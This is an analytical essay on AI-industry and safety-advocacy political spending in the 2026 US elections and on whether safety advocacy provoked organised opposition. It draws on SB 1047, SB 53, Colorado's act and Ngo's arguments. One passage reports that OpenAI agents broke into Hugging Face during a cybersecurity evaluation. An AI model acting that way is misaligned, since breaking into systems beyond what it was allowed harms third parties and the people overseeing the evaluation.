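Adding up the individual committees' spending can count the same money twice. When the lead committee gives $5 million to Think Big and Think Big spends it on advertisements, both report the $5 million as spending. Totals for federal races, meanwhile, leave out money for state races. The first-quarter filing lists $3 million in "other disbursements," which the Tech Oversight Project (2026) identified as going to a new committee for the Florida governor's race.

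Public First's claim to have spent more than $63 million needs the same caution. Sledge put the two networks' combined primary spending at $50.7 million, so if TechCrunch's figure for Leading the Future is right, Public First spent about $23 million directly on primaries. Both then mostly stayed out of the general election. Much of the $63 million presumably went to issue advertising or gifts to other committees. The two sides therefore spent fairly similar amounts directly on primary candidates, although Transformer had suggested in April that Public First might be "a paper tiger."

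### The November results

In Bloomberg's early count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed had won and two races were undecided, so the group's final win rate is between 85 and 90 percent. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, or 59 percent.

These percentages do not show that Leading the Future was more effective. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that these groups habitually give fairly small sums to near-certain winners, partly to gain the winners' loyalty and partly to improve the groups' own records. A group that backs 40 candidates with a 95 percent chance each and eight in even races should expect 42 winners out of 48 even if its money has no effect, and Leading the Future's record is close to that.

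A count of candidates also gives small and large spending equal weight. The network spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Graham was one of 48 candidates but accounted for about 18 percent of the money the network spent supporting candidates. Early reports put the spending on Graham between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, probably because the last filings had not yet arrived. The win rate also excludes the network's most famous success, against Bores, because the network opposed him rather than supporting his opponent.

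The network did badly in competitive races. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana each lost after American Mission spent more than $500,000 on them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. White counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races decided, but her count combines several kinds of AI and crypto groups. More than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was crypto money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat two years after Fairshake helped defeat him.

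Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." He can't really know that, because Democrats won across the country, including in places where AI was not an important issue, and Republicans in competitive seats lost with or without help from AI donors. Graham's loss in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points is remarkable, but Elon Musk also spent roughly $224 million in Texas and saw Republicans lose nearly every statewide race, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The wave also distorted Public First's record, since several of the Republicans it had supported lost while its Democrats did better. In Colorado, it spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of the state's AI act, but Evans might well have lost without that spending.

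To measure the money's effect, someone would have to compare each result with a forecast made before the spending began and with similar races that got no AI money. Even that comparison would miss cases where fear of the spending was enough. If a legislator dropped a bill in 2025 after hearing about Leading the Future's budget, the network got what it wanted without spending anything on his race. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors tougher AI rules, said early in 2026 that members of both parties were scared the industry would repeat Fairshake's success. They probably have less reason to be scared after November.

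Winning candidates also do not necessarily vote as their donors hope. The network spent $1.1 million supporting Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, who called for "federal guardrails" after he won. It also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation had more than two dozen members by the end of November, and one of its three chairs is a Texas Republican.

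### OpenAI's position and Brockman's withheld gift

AI incidents in the summer of 2026 made the industry's position harder to defend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

That was a real concession, since OpenAI was asking for duties that a government could enforce. But Leading the Future also wants a national rule. Whether the two agree depends on how strict the rule would be and whether it would override state laws. OpenAI had already asked for federal regulation when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

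Brockman made a clearer break in September, when he backed out of giving the network another $25 million. NDTV Profit links his decision to complaints from OpenAI employees after the Bores race, so the summer's incidents may not have been the main reason. Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again and began a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

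The companies accepted voluntary commitments more readily than laws. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Some of its commitments resemble duties in SB 1047, but news reports described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

Leading the Future became more cautious but kept spending. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections, and experts he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was. The network says instead that money has more effect in primaries because voters know less about the candidates. Both explanations could be true. Its late spending on Graham shows it was still willing to fight a contested race in public, and it plans to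 continue in 2028.

### Safety advocates or regulation in general

The network's spending against Bores is the best evidence that it was targeting AI safety advocates. He had written a law about catastrophic risk, and nearly all of the network's direct spending against candidates went toward opposing him. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, has also warned against giving up the country's technological future to "extreme ideological gatekeepers," which sounds more like effective altruists than people who worry about hiring software.

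But almost four-fifths of the network's total went to supporting candidates, many of them in safe seats and with little record on AI. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group that studies election money, told Scripps News that the spending depended mainly on whether a candidate would build data centers or deregulate AI in the district. Building the Future existed specifically to defend data centers, and the dispute over them has little to do with fears of human extinction. Andreessen and Horowitz also had wider interests. Politico puts their political contributions for the election at $116 million, most of it for Republicans, so the $50 million their firm gave to Leading the Future was less than half of the total.

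The push for preemption is better evidence of the campaign's targets than its choice of candidates, because preemption would have changed the law directly. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked nearly every kind of state AI law, and the administration's lawyers went after Colorado's AI discrimination law. A campaign against AI safety advocates alone would have concentrated on laws like SB 53. Only one major proposal, the FRONTIER Act, singled out the advocates' laws, and it would have replaced them with stricter federal duties. In the same months, CCIA fought a broad Connecticut AI law, which the governor signed despite the group's request for a veto.

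The donors therefore seem to have wanted to limit costly AI rules in general, especially state rules. AI safety advocates were a convenient first target because Bores was running for an open seat and had written one of the best-known state laws. Their work also gave the industry a specific law to oppose. Without the RAISE Act, the industry would have had little reason to spend $8 million against a New York assemblyman.

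## Whether safety advocacy provoked the opposition

The RAISE Act explains why Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target, but not why rich donors wanted a super PAC for AI. People who blame AI safety advocates for the opposition usually mean that the advocates turned scattered critics into an organized enemy. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, made the most careful version of this argument.

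### Ngo's argument

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking," meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and trying to prevent the release of research and model weights. He accepted that nobody achieves anything without some of this, but he thought this community did more of it than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, feel that time is short, and focus on elites who think alike.

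Ngo thinks outsiders often ignore the arguments for a policy and look at who would gain power, because they can't check anyone's motives. He considers this sensible, since people often invent arguments afterward to justify seeking power. The reactions he lists include criticism of billionaire funding, conspiratorial journalism, complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI will follow, and an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI.

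In the discussion below the post, he went further, saying that the safety community's hostility to open-weight models was perhaps the biggest reason e/acc had grown from a group of anonymous Twitter users into an organized political force. He said he had seen e/acc flags daring the government to come and take people's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He had also talked to libertarians who he thought were too mature to join a movement over memes, but who had moved toward e/acc because they too opposed SB 1047.

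Put together, the case has five premises:

1. AI safety advocates visibly sought money, staff and influence.
2. People resist groups that seem to be gathering power, even groups with good reasons.
3. The advocates' proposals threatened open-weight developers and their users, many of whom disliked regulation but had not organized against AI rules.
4. Opponents organized when the proposals appeared, and because of them.
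5. Without the proposals, they would have put their energy into something else.

Good evidence supports the premise that safety advocacy had visible influence. Reporters had documented the fellowships and grants in Washington by October 2023, and the people involved did not deny them.

The general claim about resistance to power is harder to apply. It fits the journalists and ethics researchers on Ngo's list fairly well, but it seems a poor fit for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) or OpenAI's president, who had far more money than the advocates and did not need to defend themselves against a stronger group. Ngo notes that AI companies also seek power and that society distrusts them for it, so his theory can also explain why people resist the advocates' opponents.

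The proposals did threaten open-weight developers. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047, collected examples in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an article for the technology publication Pirate Wires. He reports that the Center for AI Safety had proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in SB 1047. He also says that Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI policy, had suggested making it a felony to release open models far smaller than Meta's Llama 3. Ball was trying to make the movement look extreme, and such proposals did not represent all of it, but a programmer who read them had good reason to worry.

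Ngo has much less evidence that these proposals made people organize. The flags are about seizing hardware, which is closer to Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to register chips and limit computing power than to any rule on open-weight models. When a critic asked for more evidence, Ngo answered that nothing "legible" came to mind. He relied on his impressions as one of the few people who knew both communities well, which are worth something but can't be checked by anyone else.

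Ngo's critics mostly attacked the last premise. One thought that people who want AI as fast as possible would have fought any regulation of it. Ngo thought this argument was far too quick, because people can have a motive for years without organizing. Silicon Valley had been on bad terms with Democrats for a decade before it organized against them. He also thought the same enthusiasm for innovation could have gone into supporting a politician like Vivek Ramaswamy, who had no strong views on AI.

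Another critic argued that even if nobody had mentioned open-weight models and SB 1047 had never existed, someone would eventually have proposed a rule that accelerationists hated, and they would have organized then. Ngo did not really dispute this. He advised advocates to write proposals that would be useless in about a fifth of the scenarios that worry them, because trying to cover that last fifth provokes disproportionate resistance. For example, people who expect the danger to come from large labs would leave open-weight models alone. But another participant pointed out that Meta was the largest supplier of open-weight models, so an exemption meant for hobbyists would also have covered one of the richest companies in the world.

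Given this exchange, Ngo's argument explains the opposition's size and timing more convincingly than its existence. A later reviewer gave the post a score of zero for a related reason, arguing that American voters are so sorted into parties that any issue polarizes once it becomes prominent, and that advocates could not have prevented this without changing the electoral system. That is too fatalistic, since Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in 2025. But the reviewer is right that advocates need public attention to pass laws, and that the same attention gives politicians a reason to take sides.

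### What the opponents say provoked them

Brian Chau, a writer who opposed SB 1047, claimed in 2024 that before the bill appeared, academics and the industry had little reason to lobby legislators, and that many were shocked lawmakers took the Center for AI Safety seriously. His claim about lobbying is false for large companies. Sam Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery had testified to the Senate about AI rules in May 2023, and the nine business associations that opposed SB 1047 at its first hearing already had lobbyists. The claim is much more plausible for startup founders and university researchers, many of whom joined the fight over the bill.

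Ball gives a similar account of Washington. He writes that after ChatGPT appeared, politicians felt they had to do something, and they listened to AI safety groups because these were "the only ones who showed up." Starting in the fall of 2023, the Senate held forums with more than 150 AI leaders and others, including union representatives and venture capitalists. A Senate working group's report in May 2024 largely advised against rushing into burdensome rules for AI models. Ball thinks California skipped this step because State Senator Scott Wiener relied on the Center for AI Safety.

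The phrase "showed up" is unfair to the companies, whose chief executives had themselves asked for regulation. But if Ball is right about the forums, much of what looks like a counter-mobilization was other interested people joining the discussion after the advocates had. The advocates' success gave them a reason to join, but that does not mean the advocates provoked them by doing something wrong.

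The article also shows how criticism within a movement can help its opponents. Ball quoted Ngo's phrase "structurally power-seeking" against the bill while it was still in the Assembly. He added that Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, had cofounded a startup that might have sold compliance services under SB 1047. After Pirate Wires reported on the company, Hendrycks announced that he intended to divest. The company's potential to profit from the law gave people who already suspected the bill's supporters of self-interest more reason to do so, although Ball does not show that the company influenced the bill's text.

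Ball was not a neutral witness, since he later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that interviewed him. But his reasons for opposing most AI rules depend little on the advocates' tone. In *2023*, an essay about the views he formed that year, Ball says that Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes bothered him less than the prediction that a superintelligent AI could quickly develop molecular machines and take over the world. He writes that he would support a ban too if he believed that prediction, but he doesn't, because he thinks intelligence cannot replace experiments, capital or knowledge that nobody has written down.

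Ball also thinks that training an AI to hold certain values is a form of expression that the government has no right to control. This objection would apply as much to a rule on chatbot bias as to one on catastrophe. In *Be It Enacted*, he says his newsletter had covered excessive state regulation almost from its start in early 2024. He would probably have opposed many state AI laws even if the safety movement had stayed quiet, though he might have had a smaller audience.

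### Krishnan's grievances

The most detailed complaint from inside the Trump administration came from Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, after David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering in October 2025. The blogger Zvi quotes much of it in *AI #138 Part 2*. He thinks AI may well kill everyone, but he treated the complaint as a serious attempt at discussion.

Krishnan acknowledged that AI safety organizations had smart people doing good technical work, some of them his friends. But he said they lacked humility about their biases and their staff thought too much alike. He asked how many of their employees put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 10 percent, and why Open Philanthropy and similar organizations funded most of the people who forecast AI's arrival. He also asked how often they talked to people who sell AI or use it at home. He wrote that it is "hard to trust policy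 work" when an ideology seems to lie behind it.

He also imagined someone in 1997 studying Google's method of ranking web pages, deciding that it would help people make biological weapons, and stopping it. Zvi replied that almost nobody had raised such alarms about search engines, while many people had been raising them about AI since long before it worked. That answers the comparison well, but his response to the question about funding is weaker. He says that hardly anyone else will pay for such forecasts, which may be true, but a skeptical official would still see that one philanthropy funded much of the evidence.

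These grievances fit Ngo's theory closely, because most of them concern who the advocates are and who pays them rather than specific rules. But Krishnan had reasons to present the conflict this way. He was a general partner at a16z from 2021 until November 2024, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks officials' business ties. Two months after his statement, Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which Krishnan was "instrumental in crafting," according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*. The order targeted state AI rules in general, including Colorado's law on discrimination, and Krishnan would presumably have opposed those rules even if the forecasters had been more diverse.

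Sacks made a far less careful accusation the following month. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. If he believed this, he had a business reason to fight the advocates even when they weren't proposing a law, because in his view they were frightening his industry's customers. But people distrust AI for other reasons too, such as fear for their jobs and privacy, and Sacks's theory probably overstates the advocates' influence on public opinion.

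People in political fights often say that the other side started it, so Brad Carson's statement that he founded Public First in response to Leading the Future should be treated with caution. Concessions by AI safety supporters are somewhat better evidence, because the supporters gain little by making them. Zvi thinks that demands for premature or decades-long pauses, which looked crazy to outsiders, were "a key factor in the creation of negative polarization." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who disagreed with much of Krishnan's statement, agreed that parts of the field had relied too much on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that the field had lobbied and had influenced the Biden administration. But neither of them names a donor who funded the opposition because of safety advocacy.

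In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht treated Krishnan's list as an opening for negotiation and a first step toward saying how the safety movement would have to change. He wanted the two sides to trade preemption of state laws for federal rules on frontier safety. If Leicht was right, the hostility was partly a bargaining position. But most of the changes Krishnan requested would have required nothing from the industry, and the advocates could have made all of them and still wanted SB 53.

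### Warnings about the politics of a pause

Some people who feared AI predicted trouble during the 2023 campaign. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, argued that people who asked for a pause should learn from opponents of new housing. In England, these opponents defend the countryside, affordable homes and wildlife, and set conditions that developers struggle to meet, rather than campaigning to "pause housebuilding." Clare wanted AI advocates to similarly ask for safety audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for people who lose their jobs. Companies would have to prove that their models were safe before releasing them.

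Readers of the post doubted the comparison. One pointed out that successful campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified crops had openly opposed the technology itself. Another said that Extinction Rebellion's demand for net-zero British emissions by 2025 had helped make the government's 2050 target look moderate. A third reported survey estimates that a pause on AI research had majority support, with 51 percent in favor and 25 percent opposed, although regulation was more popular, at 70 percent to 21 percent.

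SB 1047 was an unusually direct test of Clare's advice. Much as he had recommended, it required audits, published safety plans and reasonable care rather than a pause, but it still met the largest campaign against any AI bill until then. A softer demand was not enough to prevent organized opposition, at least when it came with liability. SB 53 was softer still and became law, so he was right that the size of the demand matters, but advocates had to reduce their demands much further than he had suggested.

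The first version of the post, dated 23 October, may also explain why opponents distrusted moderate proposals. In it, Clare wrote that the regulations would "ostensibly" aim at safety, and that if they temporarily stopped AI systems from being built, it would be because developers couldn't meet them. He removed both remarks the next day after readers responded, and added that his proposal was not about pausing AI. But a suspicious startup founder who had read the original would have concluded that regulation was a disguised pause.

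Nora Belrose made a different argument, though people often mention the two together because she also used the word "backfire." *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) considers what would happen if the campaign succeeded. It argues that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models, and that the least cautious developers would move to countries without a pause. Chips would also keep improving. If their performance for the price doubled every two and a half years, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a decade, and suddenly ending the pause could then cause a dangerous jump in capabilities.

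Belrose's arguments do not depend on a pause campaign angering anyone. Clare's argument is about politics and could be right even if a pause would make everyone safer, which the title of his post allows. *We're Not Ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the two concerns. It says a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next party in power was likely to overturn, was enforced unevenly and did not slow progress in hardware and algorithms. Biden's executive order did not impose a pause, but it was just as easy to revoke.

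Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centers when Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* called a pause "bad policy and worse politics." Leicht considered the bill a pause on frontier AI in another form. The bill shows that a pause can attract politicians, but its sponsors, two of the best-known figures on the American left, are also the ones most likely to make Republicans oppose it.

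Critics also say that the AI safety movement's warnings sped up the AI race by convincing investors, engineers and governments that powerful AI was worth building. Ngo mentions that AI safety advocates were involved in founding three leading AI labs, and Open Philanthropy helped fund OpenAI. Advocates could have indirectly increased the opposition by helping to create companies that later had billions of dollars to protect. But most of this happened years before the 2023 surge, and a faster race could have happened without any political opposition.

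### Colorado and other laws without an extinction rationale

The response to Colorado's 2024 AI act suggests that an AI law could draw industry opposition even if it had nothing to do with extinction. The act dealt with algorithmic discrimination, for instance by software that helps decide who gets a job. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department still sued over it, and the state later weakened it.

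xAI's lawsuit is especially revealing because Musk had endorsed SB 1047. He supported a bill based on catastrophic risk, but his company went to court over a law based on discrimination. That is the opposite of what the alarm explanation would predict, though Musk has long worried about AI catastrophe and has strong opinions on political bias in chatbots, so he is not a typical owner.

Colorado is an imperfect control. The lawsuits came after the industry had organized against SB 1047, so they aren't evidence of what companies would have done without that bill. Trump's objections to Colorado's act were also partly about civil rights, which makes it harder to separate commercial motives from partisan ones. Colorado enacted its law in 2024, the same year California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which suggests that the opposition was less effective in Colorado at first. Lobbying records from that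 year would be the best evidence of whether companies also put less effort into opposing the law there.

A closer comparison is California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill to protect children from harmful chatbots. Zvi reports that a16z's lobbyists and their usual allies fought hard against it. According to an account he quotes, one industry group spent more than $50,000 in three months on over 90 digital ads about California politics, including more than two dozen against this bill. TechNet, a trade association, separately spent roughly $10,000. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and signed a weaker child-safety bill, SB 243, which requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to remind children every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Companies disagreed about whether to fight SB 243.

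| Law or bill | Main concern | Severity | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Catastrophe | Higher | Broad and public | Veto |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Catastrophe | Lower | Mild from large companies, stronger from trade groups | Law |
| AB 1064, California, 2025 | Child safety | Higher | Lobbying and advertisements | Veto |
| SB 243, California, 2025 | Child safety | Lower | Divided | Law |
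| Colorado AI act, 2024 | Discrimination | Higher | Lawsuits and federal pressure | Law, then a weaker replacement |

In these cases, how much a bill demanded predicts the opposition better than whether its supporters talked about extinction. Five bills are a small sample, and the same governor decided four of them. The critics of AB 1064 also had a good argument. Zvi thought its definition of a companion chatbot would have covered ChatGPT and its standards might have been impossible to meet. Someone could oppose the bill for those drafting problems without being hostile to every costly rule.

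The campaigns also differed greatly in size. Zvi notes that the sums he quotes were small, whereas SB 1047 had drawn in members of Congress, famous researchers and many startup founders. So talk of catastrophe may have made a fight larger or more bitter, even if there would have been one anyway.

### How much one such case should change the odds

Invented probabilities can make this reasoning clearer. Suppose someone initially thinks the alarm and commercial explanations are equally likely to account for most of the organized opposition. She then learns that the industry paid for a campaign against a child-safety bill. She would have given this a 90 percent chance if the commercial explanation is right and a 30 percent chance if the alarm explanation is right.

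To update, she multiplies her starting odds by the ratio of these two chances:

1/1 × 0.90/0.30 = 3/1

She should now put the commercial explanation at 75 percent and the alarm explanation at 25 percent. If she had started with odds of four to one in favor of alarm, the same fact would have raised the commercial explanation from 20 percent to about 43 percent.

The result depends on the 30 percent estimate. Companies lobby against costly rules all the time, and would do so even if fear of "doomers" had created the super PACs, so one might put the chance at 75 percent instead. The ratio would then be only 1.2, which would move someone from even odds to about 55 percent for the commercial explanation. For AB 1064, the higher figure seems fairer, because a few dozen advertisements amount to ordinary lobbying.

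Support for the failed 2025 moratorium would be stronger evidence against the idea that safety advocacy provoked the opposition, because groups that mainly objected to talk of extinction would be unlikely to back a ban on nearly all state AI laws. But multiplying the effects of these cases together would overcount the evidence, because many of the same trade groups and investors appear in all of them.

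### The four explanations against the record

The alarm explanation accounts better for what opponents said than for what they did about actual laws. Marc Andreessen published his essay a week after the extinction statement, when no AI safety bill existed, and Vice President Vance rejected the theme of safety in Paris when there was no rule to oppose. But Zvi notes that Sacks had praised SB 53 as a possible model for a national law about a week before he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. If fear-mongering had been his main objection, he should have disliked a law that required companies to publish plans for preventing catastrophe. He seems to have accepted laws about catastrophic risk as long as they cost companies little.

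SB 53 is also strong evidence for the proposal explanation, as is the timing of a16z's public campaign against SB 1047, which came after the bill had passed the state Senate. The explanation is weaker for Leading the Future. By the time the network launched in August 2025, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Trump had revoked Biden's order. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June, which may have given the founders some reason to act. But the US Senate had also rejected the moratorium almost unanimously on 1 July. That vote showed donors who wanted one national rule that they had almost no reliable allies in the Senate, and funding a super PAC is a sensible way to gain some.

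The best evidence for the commercial explanation comes from cryptocurrency. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had also funded. Fairshake was created even though nobody had warned that cryptocurrency would cause human extinction. Once the two men had seen the method work, they would quite likely have used it against any AI rules that became expensive, regardless of who wrote them.

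Demand for such rules would also have existed without the safety movement. Zvi discusses polling in which Americans of all parties wanted AI companies to be liable for a wide range of harms, including harm from a chatbot's advice. He thinks such liability would go much too far, and it is stricter in some ways than SB 1047's standard of reasonable care. A legislator who had never heard of AI safety advocates could have proposed it and united the whole industry in opposition.

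But commercial interest does not reliably predict which side a company will take. Anthropic sells the same kind of product as OpenAI but has helped to fund Public First, which wants stricter rules. Anthropic's leaders may expect to lose less from such rules, but they also believe the warnings. Commercial interest also does not easily explain e/acc, whose members wrote posts without pay. Many of them did not work in AI.

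Partisanship explains less of the opposition. It accounts well for Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order, along with 77 other orders and actions, on his first day in office. But most of the politicians who publicly opposed California's SB 1047 were Democrats, and Leading the Future has supported candidates from both parties.

Trump's officials became more cautious in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding ways to attack computer systems. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120. This shift suggests that Republicans had reasons for rejecting AI safety other than Democrats' support for it. Evidence of a danger to national security apparently persuaded them more than the advocates had.

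### Causing a fight or giving it a target, a date or a name

"Provoked" can describe several kinds of influence. Safety advocates caused the opposition if, without their actions, it would not have existed or would have been much smaller. They could also have had a lesser influence, determining only when the opponents began, whom they attacked or what they called their enemies.

Safety advocates clearly gave their opponents a name to use against them, because their habit of discussing "p(doom)" made "doomer" an easy insult. Their ties to effective altruism also gave opponents a single network to blame. Advocacy for regulation created targets too, since Leading the Future would have had little interest in Bores if he had not worked on AI regulation in the legislature. The timing of the campaign by startup founders, a16z and Y Combinator depended largely on SB 1047's progress through the California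 legislature.

Safety advocacy provoked some parts of the opposition more clearly than others. The founders' letter against SB 1047 could not have existed without the bill. Ngo is probably also right that AI safety proposals helped make e/acc more political, though his evidence is thin. Leading the Future is much harder to attribute to the advocates, because most of the more than 1,100 state AI bills of 2025 had other origins. Even with half as many bills, the industry would have wanted Congress to override them, and it had donors who already knew how to run such a campaign.

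The advocates may have caused some of the opposition without deserving blame for it. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike Levine objected to the claim that AI safety "created the conflict in the first place." He said this treats an unregulated industry as the natural state of things and any attempt at oversight as an attack. That is a fair point about responsibility, but even if advocates were entirely justified in proposing SB 1047, they still had to consider whether a milder bill would have achieved most of the same good and made fewer enemies.

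## Whether earlier advocacy would have met opposition sooner

Advocates might have provoked less opposition by proposing a milder bill or by starting earlier, though the effect of starting earlier is harder to judge. An earlier start might have given opponents more years to organize, or it might have produced rules before many companies had a reason to fight them.

### What "earlier" could mean

AI safety advocates could have begun warning the public, working quietly with officials, or drafting laws around 2015, when AI was good at recognizing images but hardly anyone could use it to write. Or they could have begun in about 2020, when OpenAI had built GPT-3, a language model that wrote passable prose, and the European Commission was preparing a law on AI.

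Some of this really happened, so only part of the question is hypothetical:

| | Around 2015 | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings | Famous people gave them, without an organized campaign | Advocates could have pointed to GPT-3, which few outsiders had used |
| Quiet work with officials | Researchers advised the White House in 2016 | Think tanks with money from effective altruist donors were already doing it |
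| Draft laws | None on catastrophic risk | The EU was writing a general AI law, and no American bill resembled SB 1047 |

Anyone who imagines an earlier campaign in the United States is therefore mostly imagining an earlier bill, or warnings with an organization behind them.

Elon Musk's 2017 warning to American governors about AI and the 2023 pause letter differ in more than their dates. Musk was one famous man answering questions at a conference, while the letter was a public document with a specific demand and thousands of signatures. If the letter met more resistance, the timing may have had little to do with it. A fair comparison would need the same kind of people to have brought the same request, such as the reporting duty in President Biden's order, to the same officials in both 2020 and 2023. No such pair of cases exists, so the real cases can only narrow the possibilities.

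### Arguments about an earlier start

Earlier advocacy might have drawn critics sooner without provoking organized opposition. Warnings attract critics, and Marc Andreessen published his attack on "doomers" only a week after the extinction statement. If Richard Ngo is right that people resist groups that seem to be gathering power, they would presumably have resisted in 2015 too, and they would have had eight more years to find donors and practice their arguments. But a critic's essay does a movement little harm. Sociologists who study countermovements expect people to organize against a movement that shows signs of success, and warnings that changed no policy would not have been such a sign.

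Early opposition might also have been weaker. Few firms had much money in advanced AI, and officials had not made up their minds about it. Leicht argues that officials were still undecided in 2023, when politicians wanted someone to explain AI to them. Advocates could stress national security to conservatives and corporate power to liberals. By 2025, politicians thought they understood AI, and an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. If it helped advocates in 2023 to reach politicians who were still undecided, advocates who arrived in 2015 or 2020 might have had an even easier time.

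Leicht does not extend his argument to earlier advocacy, with good reason. Politicians wanted an explanation in 2023 because ChatGPT had made AI seem urgent. In 2015, a senator with no opinion about AI also had no reason to meet with advocates. Good first impressions may not last, either. A reader of Leicht's essay compared the situation to the American debate over banning nuclear tests, in which scientists relied on their expertise to argue for a ban until equally qualified scientists questioned it. SB 1047's opponents likewise found their own expert, Fei-Fei Li.

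The point about money is stronger. John Hickenlooper, then the Democratic governor of Colorado, made it after hearing Musk in 2017. He told an interviewer that governments usually wait until something gets out of hand, and that "once you get to regulating something, everyone's got a self-interest," because a rule then takes away something somebody already has (KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017)). Colorado passed an AI act in 2024, and Musk's company sued over it.

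Advocacy before ChatGPT might have drawn very little support or opposition. Pew's surveys are some evidence for this, since Americans' concern about AI did not rise much until 2023. A campaign in 2020 would have had few worried voters to mobilize. However, legislators sometimes regulate things that voters ignore, and lobbyists read draft laws even when the public does not.

### Alexander's case for restraint

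Before 2023, most advocates chose not to confront AI companies. Scott Alexander explained why in the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, dated 8 August 2022 (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), less than four months before ChatGPT's release. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one community whose members went to the same parties, and said that AI safety worked like this. The question he got most often about AI safety was why the movement did not oppose the companies.

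Alexander answered that people worried about AI safety had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these three companies were also the most likely to respond to criticism. If shame slowed them down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. A law could slow every American company at once, but it would not affect China. He illustrated the problem with invented dates. Stopping OpenAI from building a superintelligent AI in 2040 might mean that Facebook built one in 2044, and stopping Facebook might mean that China built one in 2048.

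Alexander also thought the movement would lose advantages it already had if it turned against the AI companies, and he called the argument for doing so "pretty slim." The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward safety work, but a campaign against their field might make them see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to common safety policies or help draft rules.

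*Let's think about slowing down AI*, a reply by the researcher Katja Grace of AI Impacts, summarized and disputed these reasons. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum singled out her objection to treating a slowdown campaign as a betrayal. Grace wrote that if companies reacted badly, advocates should describe the problem as "we might get punished," because "defection" wrongly implies that they would be doing something immoral. She was right about the word, but Alexander was predicting what the companies and researchers would do, and punishment hurts a movement even when it is undeserved.

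The record since then is mixed. Advocates mostly avoided conflict with AI companies until 2023, but OpenAI's president still became one of the main donors to Leading the Future. Anthropic, however, became a major donor to the advocates' side, about as much help as Alexander could have hoped for from a friendly company.

Restraint also had a drawback that he did not discuss. Staying close to the companies was supposed to avoid a conflict, but it made the charge of regulatory capture easier to believe. He suggested that rules letting only three big companies research powerful AI, slowly and carefully, would please both the companies and the safety movement. He hated the idea as "a sort-of-libertarian" but said he would accept it if nothing else worked. Ten months later, Andreessen accused the movement of wanting nearly the same arrangement.

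### The reaction to the warnings of 2014–2017

Prominent people had also warned about AI before 2023, though on a smaller scale. In 2014, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon," and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how people might lose control of an AI much smarter than they are. Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates gave warnings too.

Critics soon responded. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries" who had stirred up fear of AI (ITIF 2016). The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, complained that doomsday talk frightened policymakers and the public and would probably reduce support for AI research. He wanted the country to accelerate AI development instead. Effective accelerationism was announced six years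 later.

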